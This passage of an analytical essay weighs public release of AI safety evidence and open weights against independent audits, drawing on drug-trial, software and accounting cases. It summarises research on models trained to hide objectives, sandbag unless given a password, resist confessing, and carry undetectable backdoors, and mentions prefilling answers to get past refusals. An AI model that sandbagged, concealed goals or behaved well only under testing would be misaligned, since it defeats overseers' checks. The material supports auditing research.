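Schneier saw no use in having "a bunch of random people" examine a cipher, and having them examine long transcripts is no more useful. Raymond's point about self-selection is a good answer to this objection, because an open release can reach a specialist whom neither the company nor its auditor would have thought to hire.

That answer is less convincing for the largest models. Tse and colleagues note that running and retraining these models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the risk of misuse comes mostly from well-resourced actors. But the same requirements exclude most honest testers. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* warns that even with an open model, a researcher may not have chosen relevant test data or be measuring what she thinks she is measuring.

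Competent people may also be busy with other things. Schneier said he could name a dozen open-source security libraries that nobody had ever evaluated. *Understanding Linus's Law for open source security* (2021) raises the awkward question of when users last reviewed any code themselves. Coding Horror's *Given Enough Money, All Bugs Are Shallow* identifies the turning point as Heartbleed, a severe bug in open-source encryption software that affected about 18% of secure websites.

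Paying people to examine released material helps only up to a point. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting security flaws. They found that a researcher's chance of finding another bug in the same program falls quickly, so researchers have good reason to move to newly launched programs, where bugs are easier to find. Some AI developers also discourage volunteers. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), several major developers of open models don't consistently promise legal protection to people who test their models in good faith, and some put legal or technical obstacles in their way.

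The advocate's best reply is to ask what would have happened without release. In eWeek's *Does Openness Help or Hurt?*, the programmer Jon Lasser recalls a secret back door in InterBase, a commercial database. Programmers took seven months to find it after the code became public, which critics thought slow, but it had already been there for seven years while the code was closed.

Release may also help even if nobody reads the files. Open Source Security's *given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow* (2026) doubts that Linus's Law was ever true, but suggests that much open code was good because its authors worried that someone would look. A company that knows it must publish its transcripts has a similar reason to test carefully. But the worry will fade if nobody looks for years. An auditor under contract must at least read the files by a certain date.

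### Uptake and the return of the expert

Suppose OpenAI publishes the transcripts of its planted-flag test, and a graduate student says that three runs counted as harmless were attacks. OpenAI replies that she has misread them. A journalist, a senator and a hospital that uses the model have to decide whom to believe. They probably can't interpret the transcripts themselves, so they will rely on the kinds of evidence Goldman recommends to novices, such as the student's credentials and interests. Even with everything public, most people still have to trust someone trained to interpret it.

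An advocate can reply that a flaw is usually easier to recognize than to find. In Raymond's account, Torvalds said that one person finds a problem and somebody else understands it, and that finding it is the bigger challenge. If the student discovers a prompt that gets past a safeguard, she can publish it and anyone can try it, so her credentials hardly matter. This reply is strong for claims that a single demonstration can refute, but weaker for disputes about judgment, such as what counts as a "substantial" attack, or about how often a model misbehaves.

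The reply also works only when someone reports a fault. If six months pass without a report, the claim may be true, or perhaps nobody capable has looked. To tell which, somebody has to find out who read which files, how carefully and with what skills. Somebody also has to sort real findings from mistakes. If 5,000 people examine a release and one in 50 raises a false alarm, there will be 100 false reports to investigate. Anyone who does all this and vouches for the result is doing much of an auditor's job. In Schneier's own example, the US government had that role, since it ran the competition for the encryption standard and chose the winner.

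After a release, outsiders still depend on experts, but they can choose which ones, as a patient can when she has her scan. This is better than having the developer choose the only expert.

### An illustrative model of detection

A simple calculation shows how readers compare with an auditor. The numbers are invented. Suppose that a share c of all the flaws in a developer's safety case is visible in the release, and that each of n readers has an independent chance p of finding any given visible flaw. One reader misses it with probability 1 − p, and all n readers miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. On average, then, the readers find this share of all flaws:

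c × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)

The idea comes from software design. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, found that a similar formula fitted 11 studies of people looking for features that make software hard to use. Nielsen later took p to be about 0.31, which means that five testers would find about 84% of the problems. People who download safety evidence will be far less thorough than people recruited to test a product. Let p be 0.001, which would be right if one reader in 100 studied the files seriously and had a one-in-ten chance of spotting a given flaw. Let c be 0.5.

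With these values, 500 readers find about 20% of all flaws and 5,000 find about 50%. More readers would add almost nothing, because the other half of the flaws are not in the release. An auditor who can see 90% of the flaws, including all the released ones, and finds 60% of those she can see would find 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of all flaws. If she and the 5,000 readers work independently, together they find nearly all of the released half, and she finds another 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% that only she can see, for a total of about 74%.

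The calculation also shows how much a lack of reported flaws should reassure you. Suppose you initially think there is a 50% chance of a serious flaw, and then nobody reports one. If d is the chance that the examiners would have found it, the remaining chance that it exists is (1 − d) / (2 − d).

| Who examines the evidence | Share of flaws found | Chance of a flaw if nobody reports one |
|---|---|---|
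| 500 readers | 20% | 45% |
| 5,000 readers | 50% | 33% |
| The auditor | 54% | 32% |
| The auditor and 500 readers | 62% | 28% |
| The auditor and 5,000 readers | 74% | 21% |

The comparison depends heavily on completeness (c). If c is below 0.54, no number of readers can outperform this auditor. At 0.6, about 2,300 readers can, and at 0.8, about 1,100 can. Release can also do better if the auditor is poor. With c still at 0.5, the 5,000 readers do better if she finds less than 55% of the flaws she can see. They also do better on average if there is more than about an 8% chance that she conceals everything she finds. This low threshold for corruption is the best argument for release that the calculation provides.

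The formula also assumes that every visible flaw is equally easy to find, which can overstate how many flaws readers will find. *Why and when five test users aren't enough* criticizes the formula's original version for unwarranted assumptions about individual differences in how people discover problems, and warns that simple counts can mislead because some problems are much more severe than others. Suppose that half the visible flaws are twice as easy to find as before and the other half are impossible for these readers to find. The average chance is still 0.001, but 5,000 readers now find only 25% of all flaws. A developer who chooses what to publish may also leave out material that would reveal the worst flaws.

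The readers may not be independent either. If thousands of them ask the same language model what is wrong with the transcripts, they will tend to miss the same things, and may together catch little more than one reader would. At 100 new readers a week, a release would also need 50 weeks to reach 5,000, and by then the developer may have replaced the model.

### Full substitutes, partial substitutes and complements

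People who say release can replace an audit may mean different things. Let V(R) be the value of what outsiders learn from release alone, V(A) from an audit alone, and V(R, A) from both.

| Relation | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Full substitute | V(R, A) = V(R) | Once there is a release, an audit adds nothing |
| Partial substitute | V(R) < V(R, A) < V(R) + V(A) | An audit still adds something, but less than it would alone |
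| Complement | V(R, A) > V(R) + V(A) | The two together are worth more than the sum of their separate values |

Release can fully replace an audit of simple arithmetic, such as recomputing a published score.

In the illustrative calculation, release partly replaces an audit. The auditor finds 54% of the flaws when she works alone but adds only about 24 percentage points when 5,000 readers are also at work. She could sensibly leave the released half to them and concentrate on the rest. If that raised her success with the hidden flaws from 60% to 80%, the total share of flaws found would rise from 74% to about 82%.

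Release and audit are complements when the problem is trust. Suppose nobody can authenticate a set of transcripts, and nobody has reason to believe the auditor. The transcripts or the auditor alone would convince few people. But if the auditor confirms that the transcripts match the company's internal records, and readers check her conclusions against the transcripts, both become much more credible. The detection formula leaves out this effect because it assumes that the files are genuine and that everyone believes the examiners' reports.

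Advocates of open models often want some form of review as well. In an essay that Bernoff quotes, Zuckerberg writes that Meta is giving its board of directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release meets them. Bernoff expects little from this because he thinks Meta has ignored such boards before. A company's own board is also not an independent auditor. Tse and colleagues would want a third party to audit an open model if it were more capable than the best closed ones, even though anyone could download the weights.

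## What happened when other fields opened their records

The illustrative calculation uses invented numbers, but in real cases outsiders have gained access to the records behind a drug trial, a flu medicine, a statistical study, widely used software and a failing company's accounts. Later events showed much of what they found and what they missed.

### A drug trial, fourteen years later

In 2001, the psychiatrist Martin Keller and his co-authors published the results of Study 329. SmithKline Beecham, now part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), had given 275 adolescents with major depression the antidepressant paroxetine, the older drug imipramine or a placebo for eight weeks. Keller's team called paroxetine "generally well tolerated and effective". *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, which draws on documents from a lawsuit, attributes every draft of the Study 329 paper to a ghostwriter at a medical communications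 company. Keller and his co-authors deny this.

In 2013, a group of researchers asked companies to correct trials they had misreported, and encouraged outsiders to do so if the companies would not. GSK did not offer to correct Study 329. Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015), in *Restoring Study 329*, went back to the company's records and found that, contrary to the original report, paroxetine had worked no better than the placebo and had done more harm.

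The trial's designers had chosen two main measures of success in advance. One was the change on a depression scale from 0 to 52, on which they considered a difference of 4 points clinically meaningful. Scores fell by 10.7 points with paroxetine and 9.1 with the placebo, and chance could easily account for the differences among the three groups (P = 0.20). Keller's team found a significant benefit only on four measures that appear in no version of the plan. Le Noury and colleagues got the same figures as GSK's clinical study report, the company's long technical account of the trial, which was already on its website. The dispute was over which outcomes counted, and anyone with that report and some statistical training could have pursued it.

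Harm was much more difficult to assess because the researchers needed the case report forms, about 77,000 pages on which the trial's doctors had recorded what happened to each patient. GSK let them view the forms only on a remote screen, one page at a time, without printing or annotating them, so effectively only one person could do the work. Le Noury and colleagues spent about a thousand hours on the forms of 93 patients, a third of the total, choosing those who had left the trial or were known to have become suicidal. At least 1,000 pages were missing. In the forms of 31 paroxetine patients, they found 159 adverse events, while GSK's listing had 136.

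The labels given to adverse events hid more than omissions did. The company's coding system filed suicidal thoughts and acts under "emotional lability", and Keller's team grouped psychiatric problems with headaches and dizziness, which were common in every group and so made the differences between groups look smaller. Keller's paper has five paroxetine patients with suicidal or self-injurious behavior, GSK's study report has seven, and the re-analysis has eleven, partly because it includes the weeks when patients were coming off the drug. The placebo counts are one, one and two. Even the count of eleven depends on judgment, and Le Noury and colleagues identify three patients whom other readers might classify differently.

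The researchers were not neutral. David Healy had been an expert witness for people suing GSK over paroxetine, and a law firm had paid Jon Jureidini to analyze company documents for a class action over Study 329. To limit the effect of their views, the team kept to the original plan, coded adverse events without knowing which treatment each patient had received, and published their working data.

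The reanalysis of Study 329 looks like a success for release, though it was closer to an audit by unpaid critics than to publication. Only users whom GSK approved could see the decisive forms, and GSK also approved the researchers' plan of analysis before they began.

Regulators with access to the data had also reached the right verdict on efficacy more than a decade before the re-analysis. Doshi (2015), in *No correction, no retraction, no apology, no comment*, reports that in 2002 an officer of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) called Study 329 a failed trial because neither drug had clearly outperformed the placebo. That year, American doctors wrote over two million paroxetine prescriptions for children and adolescents. In June 2003, Britain's medicines regulator advised doctors against using the drug for depression in under-18s, after GSK had given it trial data. But Keller's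 paper stayed in the medical literature with its original conclusion, and outsiders needed the records to challenge it in detail.

Even then, the journal did very little. Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025) reports that it first attached a warning to the paper in September 2025, ten years after the re-analysis and three weeks after a lawyer had sued. By then, other publications had cited the paper 451 times. The warning mentions concerns but doesn't specify them. According to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026), a judge dismissed the suit in March 2026 because the lawyer lacked standing, and the journal had still not finished its own review. Demasi's *Elsevier sued over continued sale of discredited Study 329* reports that the lawyer has since sued again, this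 time to make the publisher attach a corrective notice before it sells the paper.

### The Tamiflu trials

Governments spent heavily on stocks of the flu drug Tamiflu, partly because they believed it prevented complications such as pneumonia. Cochrane, an organization that combines the results of medical trials, had supported that belief. In 2009, a Japanese pediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, pointed out to Cochrane that its evidence on complications came from a single paper that pooled ten trials, only two of which had appeared in full in journals. Hayashi is an example of Raymond's self-selected reader, since nobody had asked him to check.

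It then took the reviewers until 2013 to get the full reports from Roche, the drug's manufacturer. For their new review, *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (2014), Jefferson, Jones and colleagues set out to use clinical study reports and regulators' comments instead of journal articles. They found that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3, and increased nausea and vomiting. They found no reduction in hospital admissions and no reliable evidence that it prevented pneumonia. The FDA had again been more cautious than the published literature, since the American label already stated that nobody had shown Tamiflu to prevent serious bacterial complications.

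Researchers still disagreed after the new review. In 2015, Joanna Dobson and colleagues, funded by a grant from Roche, analyzed patient-level data from nine trials and reported fewer hospital admissions among people with confirmed flu. Jefferson's team had counted everyone who took the drug, because doctors usually can't tell who is infected when they prescribe it. Both approaches are defensible, but they measure the drug's effect in different groups of patients.

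This makes it hard to say whether policymakers failed to use the new evidence. *ECDC expert opinion on efficacy and effectiveness of neuraminidase inhibitors* (Penttinen and Catchpole, 2016) found that 24 European countries still had national recommendations on flu antivirals, generally in line with guidance from the 2009 pandemic. Policymakers may have ignored the new evidence, or they may have seen experts disagreeing about it and decided to wait.

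### Twenty-nine answers from one dataset

Dobson and Jefferson chose different patients, but statisticians can disagree even when they start from identical files and the same question, as Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) showed in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*. They gave 29 teams, 61 analysts in all, the same records of 2,053 professional footballers and 3,147 referees, and asked whether referees were more likely to send off dark-skinned players than light-skinned ones. Most of the analysts had a doctorate, and many had taught statistics.

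The teams reported their results as odds ratios, where 1 means that skin tone makes no difference. The median was 1.31, which means that the odds of a red card were 31% higher for dark-skinned players. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. Twenty of the 29 teams (69%) found a statistically significant effect, and none found one in the opposite direction.

The range makes the disagreement look larger than it was, because 26 of the 29 estimates lie between 0.89 and 1.48, and the two highest are very imprecise. But the split over significance matters to anyone who relies on a single expert, who would have had a 31% chance of picking a team that found no significant effect. Consulting three teams and taking the majority view would not have helped much. If the three were chosen at random, the chance that most of them found no significant effect is:

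(36 × 20 + 84) / 3,654 ≈ 22%

The denominator is the number of ways to choose three teams from 29. The numerator is the number of those choices that include at least two of the nine teams that found no significant effect.

Silberzahn and colleagues could not readily explain the spread by the analysts' expertise, their prior beliefs, or other analysts' ratings of their methods. The teams had made different but reasonable choices about which variables to adjust for, such as a player's position or height, and used 21 different combinations. In one case, comparing methods exposed a likely mistake. Ten teams had adjusted for a player's club and league, but the dataset gave only his current club, while his red cards came from his whole career. A team leader noticed that this adjustment might be hiding the effect, and the organizers asked those teams to rerun their analyses without it.

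The project took 20 months. All five conditions held about as well as anyone could hope, with complete data, skilled readers and organizers who made sure the work got done, but the readers still disagreed. Such disagreement is a problem for audits as well as for release, because a lone auditor would have produced one of the 29 answers and might never have learned of the others. AI evaluations have the same problem, since a single set of test runs can give three different results.

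### Heartbleed and xz

Software faults are often easier to settle, because a programmer who finds one can usually demonstrate it, but it is difficult to get someone to look. The Heartbleed bug was in a feature of the OpenSSL encryption software that lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the second sends the message back. OpenSSL did not check the stated length against the actual message. An attacker could send one letter, claim to have sent 64,000 and receive whatever was next in the server's memory, including passwords.

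Another OpenSSL developer had reviewed this code before accepting it and missed the error, which then stayed in public view from March 2012 to April 2014. Neel Mehta, a security researcher at Google, found it while auditing the code, and engineers at Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, found it independently at almost the same time while improving a testing tool. The code was complete and authentic, and plenty of people were competent to read it, but nobody who read it noticed the flaw for two years. OpenSSL had only one full-time developer, and technology companies started funding such projects properly only after the bug became public.

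In early 2024, someone using the name Jia Tan hid a back door in xz, a set of compression tools used on many Linux systems, after spending more than two years gaining the trust of the project's maintainer. The back door could let an attacker into servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who worked on databases, noticed that logins on his test systems were using too much processing power. He reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) that a failed login took 0.8 seconds with the back door and 0.3 seconds without it. He traced the delay to xz and published his findings about five weeks after the first compromised version came out, before most Linux users had received it.

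This case fits Raymond's account, because Freund was a user who ran the program, saw something odd and followed it up. Freund wrote that he was not a security researcher, but he had rare technical skill, and the attacker made mistakes. He might never have looked if the back door had been faster.

Reading the public code would not have revealed the whole back door. Freund explained that one part was only in the packaged files that Linux distributors downloaded, not in the online repository where a reviewer would naturally look. This was a failure of authenticity, because the code people could inspect differed from the code they ran. The attacker had disguised most of the rest of the back door as test data. The back door also seemed to check for certain debugging tools and stay inactive when it detected them. An AI model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test would be similarly hard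 to investigate.

### Enron's public accounts and its paid auditor

Enron, an energy-trading company in Texas, went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts every year. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $52 million, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work.

Enron had to publish those accounts, and some outside readers saw signs of trouble in them. In 1998, a group of business students at Cornell University analyzed the company for a class, suspected it might be manipulating its earnings and recommended selling the shares. In September 2000, Jonathan Weil of the *Wall Street Journal* reported that energy traders, including Enron, were booking estimates of future gains as present profit. The investor James Chanos read Weil's article and then Enron's filings. He calculated that the company was earning about 7% on its capital, probably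 less than its cost of capital. That November, he started betting that the shares would fall.

Chanos could see that something was wrong, but not exactly what. He later told Congress that he had repeatedly read the footnotes about Enron's dealings with partnerships run by one of its own executives, but could not work out what effect the dealings had. In February 2002, a committee of Enron's board with access to internal documents and staff explained that the dealings had let Enron avoid reporting almost $1 billion in losses. Most Wall Street analysts, who had the same filings as Chanos, were still recommending the shares weeks before the bankruptcy.

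Andersen had the access and skill to audit Enron properly, but failed anyway. In February 2001, its partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client and decided to keep it. Carl Bass, one of the firm's accounting experts, had objected to some of Enron's methods, and Andersen took him off Enron matters after Enron complained. An auditor who understands a problem and approves the accounts anyway is worse than none, because the approval reassures everyone else. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are paid may affect how often this happens.

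### Who did the reading, and how long it took

| Case | Readers who found the problem | Time | Weakest of the five conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 329 | Seven researchers, including psychiatrists | Two years | Uptake |
| Tamiflu | A pediatrician, then a specialist review team | Almost five years, mostly spent getting the reports | Completeness |
| Red cards | 61 analysts | 20 months | None, but readers disagreed |
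| Heartbleed | Security researchers at two companies | Two years in public view | Effort |
| xz | A database engineer | Five weeks after release | Authenticity |
| Enron | Students, a journalist and an investor | Between one and three and a half years before the bankruptcy | Completeness and uptake |

Advocates of release are right that outsiders can find problems that reviewers and auditors missed. Study 329 had passed a journal's review, Heartbleed a code review, and Enron's accounts an audit. But almost all the outsiders who found such problems had specialist training, and most of the successful investigations took months or years. The Cornell students were the closest to ordinary readers, and a professor had taught them how to detect manipulated earnings.

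These cases are also famous because somebody read the records and found something, so they leave out the records that nobody read. Shanil Ebrahim and colleagues searched the medical literature in 2014 and found only 37 published re-analyses of randomized trials, just five of them by completely independent researchers. This was partly because few trials had made their data available, and wider release would probably raise the number. But even Le Noury and colleagues, who had strong convictions and years of experience with the subject, managed to read only a third of the forms they had fought to obtain.

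### How far the comparison extends to AI

A developer can mislead readers without changing any numbers by choosing which test results to emphasize after seeing them, as Keller's team did in Study 329. The rule for what counts as a "substantial" attack can hide bad behavior as effectively as the label "emotional lability" hid suicide attempts. A summary may be enough to check a headline result, but readers need the underlying records to find harms that were mislabeled or left out.

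AI records are usually much more numerous, however. Le Noury and colleagues spent about eleven hours reviewing each patient's records. Even at one hour per run, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 70 years to read the 141,006 test runs in Anthropic's original search for incidents. Reviewers can use software to narrow the search, which GSK's remote screen did not allow, but the result then depends on what the software is set to look for.

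The law also helped outsiders. Securities law required Enron to publish accounts. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Analysis of paroxetine trial sparks debate over access to trial data*, some of the evidence on Study 329 became available through legal challenges in the United States. AI developers mostly decide which test records to publish, so a reader of released AI transcripts may start with a less complete record than Chanos had.

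Chanos also expected to make money if he was right. Google paid Mehta to look for security flaws, and lawsuits over paroxetine gave lawyers a reason to pay for analysis of GSK's documents. It is less clear who would pay an outsider to spend a year on the transcripts of an AI safety test. A rival developer might, but someone would need to check its findings too.

Slow reading of released records is a bigger problem for AI than for drugs. The re-analysis of Study 329 appeared more than seventeen years after the trial ended, but it was still relevant because paroxetine had not changed. In 2026, Gong, Zeng and colleagues were still examining how trials with serious data problems affect estimates of which antidepressants work, in *Comparative efficacy of antidepressants for acute adolescent major depressive disorder*. A two-year study of an AI model might appear after most users had moved on to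 its successor. It would still help people decide whether to believe the developer next time, but it would come too late to protect those who had used the model.

AI researchers who have a model's weights have one advantage over all of these readers, which is that they can rerun a test as often as they like, changing one condition at a time, to find out whether the developer's result holds. Le Noury and colleagues could not give paroxetine to the same adolescents again.

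## Model weights: what anyone can test, and what stays hidden

Being able to rerun a test matters most when the behavior in question is rare. Suppose a developer claims that its model attacks systems outside its task less than once in 10,000 runs. A researcher who makes n runs and sees no attack can be 95% confident that the true rate p is below the value that solves this equation:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

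She therefore needs about 30,000 runs without an attack. If she uses the developer's service, the company may block her account or update the model before she finishes. With the weights, she can keep testing as long as she can pay for the computers, but she learns only about the situations she tries.

She can also give the model text that a chat service would reject. For example, she can write the first words of an answer and have the model continue, which sometimes gets past a refusal.

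With the weights, she can also look inside the model. As the model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called activations. She can record these and fit a probe, a simple formula that estimates from them whether the model is, say, being deceptive. A sparse autoencoder, which is a more elaborate tool, splits the activations into thousands of components, many of which respond to a recognizable subject. She can also change the activations during a run, which researchers call steering, and see how the answer changes.

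Retraining helps a tester find out the most a model can do. If the model's score jumps after training on a few correct examples, it probably already had the ability, because a model can't learn much from so few.

All this takes equipment. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its 2.8 trillion weights in November. The weights fill about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when heavily compressed, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Even compressed, they are far too large for a home computer.

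### Government tests of Chinese models

Governments have the equipment to run these tests and have used it on models whose developers took no part. The leading American example is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the government recently renamed it CAISSI. Just Security counted five CAISI reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025.

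For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the testers downloaded the model and ran it on their own servers instead of using the service of its developer, Z.ai. They first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that they had set the model up properly. Even leaving out a prompt that Z.ai recommends lowered scores on mathematics tests by 5–10%.

Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI checked this with PortBench, its own private test, in which a model rewrites programs in a different programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly weaker at this than the older Opus 4.6. Z.ai had reported no results on hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards, so CAISI tested these itself. GLM-5.2 refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose,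 but it never refused in ten tasks that involved writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw).

Outsiders can also ask questions that a developer would rather avoid. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, the model's answers matched about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese and about 7% in English, a comparison that its Beijing developer, Moonshot, has little reason to publish.

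UK AISI and CAISI tested the next Kimi model without its weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and promised the weights by July 27. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on July 23. Because of the way the model was hosted, the two institutes ran only some of their tests and had to estimate its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. They still found that K3 could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it did in one of ten attempts, but their overall estimate was less certain than for other models. UK AISI planned to run its usual comparison with closed models once K3's weights were public, according to Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Jack Clark of Anthropic.

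With open weights, two institutes can examine the same file without coordinating. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports CAISI's overall estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro. UK AISI looked only at hacking and estimated that this model and GLM-5.2 were four to seven months behind the closed frontier. The two estimates are compatible because they measure different things.

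A second examiner is useful because CAISI isn't neutral. When NIST, its parent agency, announced an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek models, it quoted the commerce secretary as saying, "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". Anyone who suspects bias can download the same models and rerun the public tests. But they can't run PortBench, so they have to take the strongest evidence against Z.ai's coding claim on trust.

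Released weights may also let outsiders check only part of a claim. Moonshot said it had deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's skill at writing exploits. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company reported that the model solves 81% of the problems in one exploit test, while a version without the restrictions solved 90.5%. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, pointed out in October that nobody outside the company could check its figures until the weights appeared. The weights are now public, so outsiders can measure the released model's hacking skill on public tests. But they can't confirm the reduction, because the exploit test is internal to Moonshot and the company announced weights only for the restricted version.

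### The auditing game

Government testers mostly look for abilities and weaknesses they already have in mind. In a joint report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that these models may differ from others in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. Researchers have to plant a problem to find out whether investigators can discover it without being told what it is.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to have a hidden objective. Developers often train chat models with a reward model, a second model that scores answers roughly as people would. Marks's team invented 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, and trained the language model on documents describing them. They then rewarded it for exploiting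 some of these biases, and it began to exploit others that they had never rewarded. It had acquired a general objective of getting high scores from reward models, whether or not its answers helped the user. Finally, they trained it to conceal this objective.

Four teams had three days to look for worrying behavior in the model and explain its cause, without knowing the model's objective or how Marks's group had trained it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only prompt the model and read its replies.

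All three teams with the weights and data found the objective, and the fourth did not. The successful teams used methods including sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to make the model reveal the objective. The data were especially useful because they contained the invented documents, which described the biases in plain English. A team that had noticed chocolate in an unlikely recipe could find the explanation by searching the data.

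The result is encouraging for auditors, but it is weaker evidence for releasing weights alone, because the successful teams had both the weights and the training data, while Marks's fourth team had neither. Many open models come without their training data, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in *Beyond the Binary* (2025). Someone who downloads one of these models gets the weights that the fourth team lacked, but not the training data that the successful teams had.

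### Weights without the training data

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested auditors whose position was closer to that of someone who has only the weights. One team prepared five models. Two sandbagged by imitating a weaker model on some tests unless the input contained a "password". The other three did not sandbag, but the first team gave two of them odd habits, such as switching languages mid-reasoning, to attract false suspicion. A second team of three or four people received the weights and test results and had to identify which models were sandbagging, and on which tests. They did not know how the first team had trained the models.

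They spent 160 person-hours on the five models, did no retraining, and judged only one correctly. They thought each of the honest models was at least 90% likely to be sandbagging, and wrote that only Cedar should be deployed, although Cedar was sandbagging.

The investigators then had another 80 person-hours, this time with permission to retrain the models. When they showed Cedar a single correct demonstration, its scores rose so sharply that they raised their estimate of the chance that it was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. They also became less suspicious of one honest model. But although they had correctly judged Oak, the other sandbagger, they lost confidence in that verdict and finished with two right out of five. Oak underperformed only on hacking tasks, and they ran out of time to retrain it on those. Later analysis suggested that this retraining would probably have exposed it.

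| Investigators | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three teams in the hidden-objective game | Weights and training data | All found the objective |
| Fourth team in that game | Prompts and replies | Did not find it |
| Sandbagging team at first | Weights, but no training data or retraining | 1 of 5 models correct |
| Sandbagging team later | Weights and retraining, but no training data | 2 of 5 models correct |

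The training data probably helped a lot, but they may not explain the whole difference, because the games also differ in other ways. The sandbagging team faced opponents who had designed their models to defeat it, and it had to clear honest models as well as catch dishonest ones. A fair comparison would give teams of similar skill the same model and vary only the access.

The investigators' skill also mattered. The sandbagging team had a probe that correctly pointed to one of the dishonest models, but it also gave false alarms, so the investigators did not trust it. People with more experience using probes might have known when to believe it, or they might also have been fooled, since some of the models' odd habits were there partly to confuse probes.

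Retraining worked much better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. Training on a single correct demonstration from the relevant test always restored the sandbagging models' full performance. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. This hardly matters to someone who wants to know how dangerous a model could be, because she can use the higher score either way. Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that underperforms without having been deliberately trained to.

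In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) varied the investigators' tools while keeping the models the same. They planted 14 behaviors, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, in versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They combined two ways of planting each behavior with two ways of teaching the model not to confess, which made 56 models. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what was wrong. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

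With ordinary chat, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Tools that inspect or alter activations helped only with some models. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behavior from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. Steering the models toward honesty reduced the overall rate to 22.3%.

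The best tool reached 58.0%. It had another AI model write many varied openings, which the target model continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Sheshadri and colleagues class this as a black-box method because it doesn't involve looking inside the model. But commercial chat services seldom let users prompt a model this way, so having the weights can help even an investigator who never looks at activations. A more capable investigator than Haiku might also get more from the inspection tools. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator sometimes failed to use good evidence that tools had produced.

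Investigators are especially likely to miss a hidden behavior when it is narrow. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), investigators who could only question the model failed to expose its planted loyalty unless they knew whom it favored, and they rarely succeeded even then.

### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

Testers sometimes miss a planted behavior because they have limited time or poor tools, but some failures may be unavoidable. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a dishonest trainer can hide certain behaviors so well that finding them is computationally infeasible. In their example, a bank hires an outside firm to train a model that decides on loans. The firm builds in a backdoor, a secret way of slightly altering any application so that the model changes its decision.

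"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves two results. First, a firm can add a backdoor to any classifier so that an examiner who can only submit inputs and see outputs cannot feasibly find even one input on which it differs from the honest version. This assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as most internet commerce already does. Second, for certain simple networks, the firm can hide the backdoor even from an examiner who has all the weights and the training data. This assumes that a mathematical problem related to those behind some modern encryption is as hard as cryptographers think.

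"Undetectable" has an exact meaning here. Let T be any test that an examiner could run in a reasonable time, with an output of 1 for "backdoored". For every such T, the difference

|P(T = 1 for the backdoored model) − P(T = 1 for an honest model)|

is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of the security setting, which is roughly the length of the secret key. So no practical test does noticeably better than guessing.

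The full-access theorem applies to networks with a single layer of randomly chosen features, where the trainer deliberately hides something. It doesn't cover large language models. It rules out a general guarantee that anyone with the weights, the data and enough patience can find whatever is there. It doesn't imply that every deliberate backdoor, or a harmful tendency that emerged by accident, would be this hard to find.

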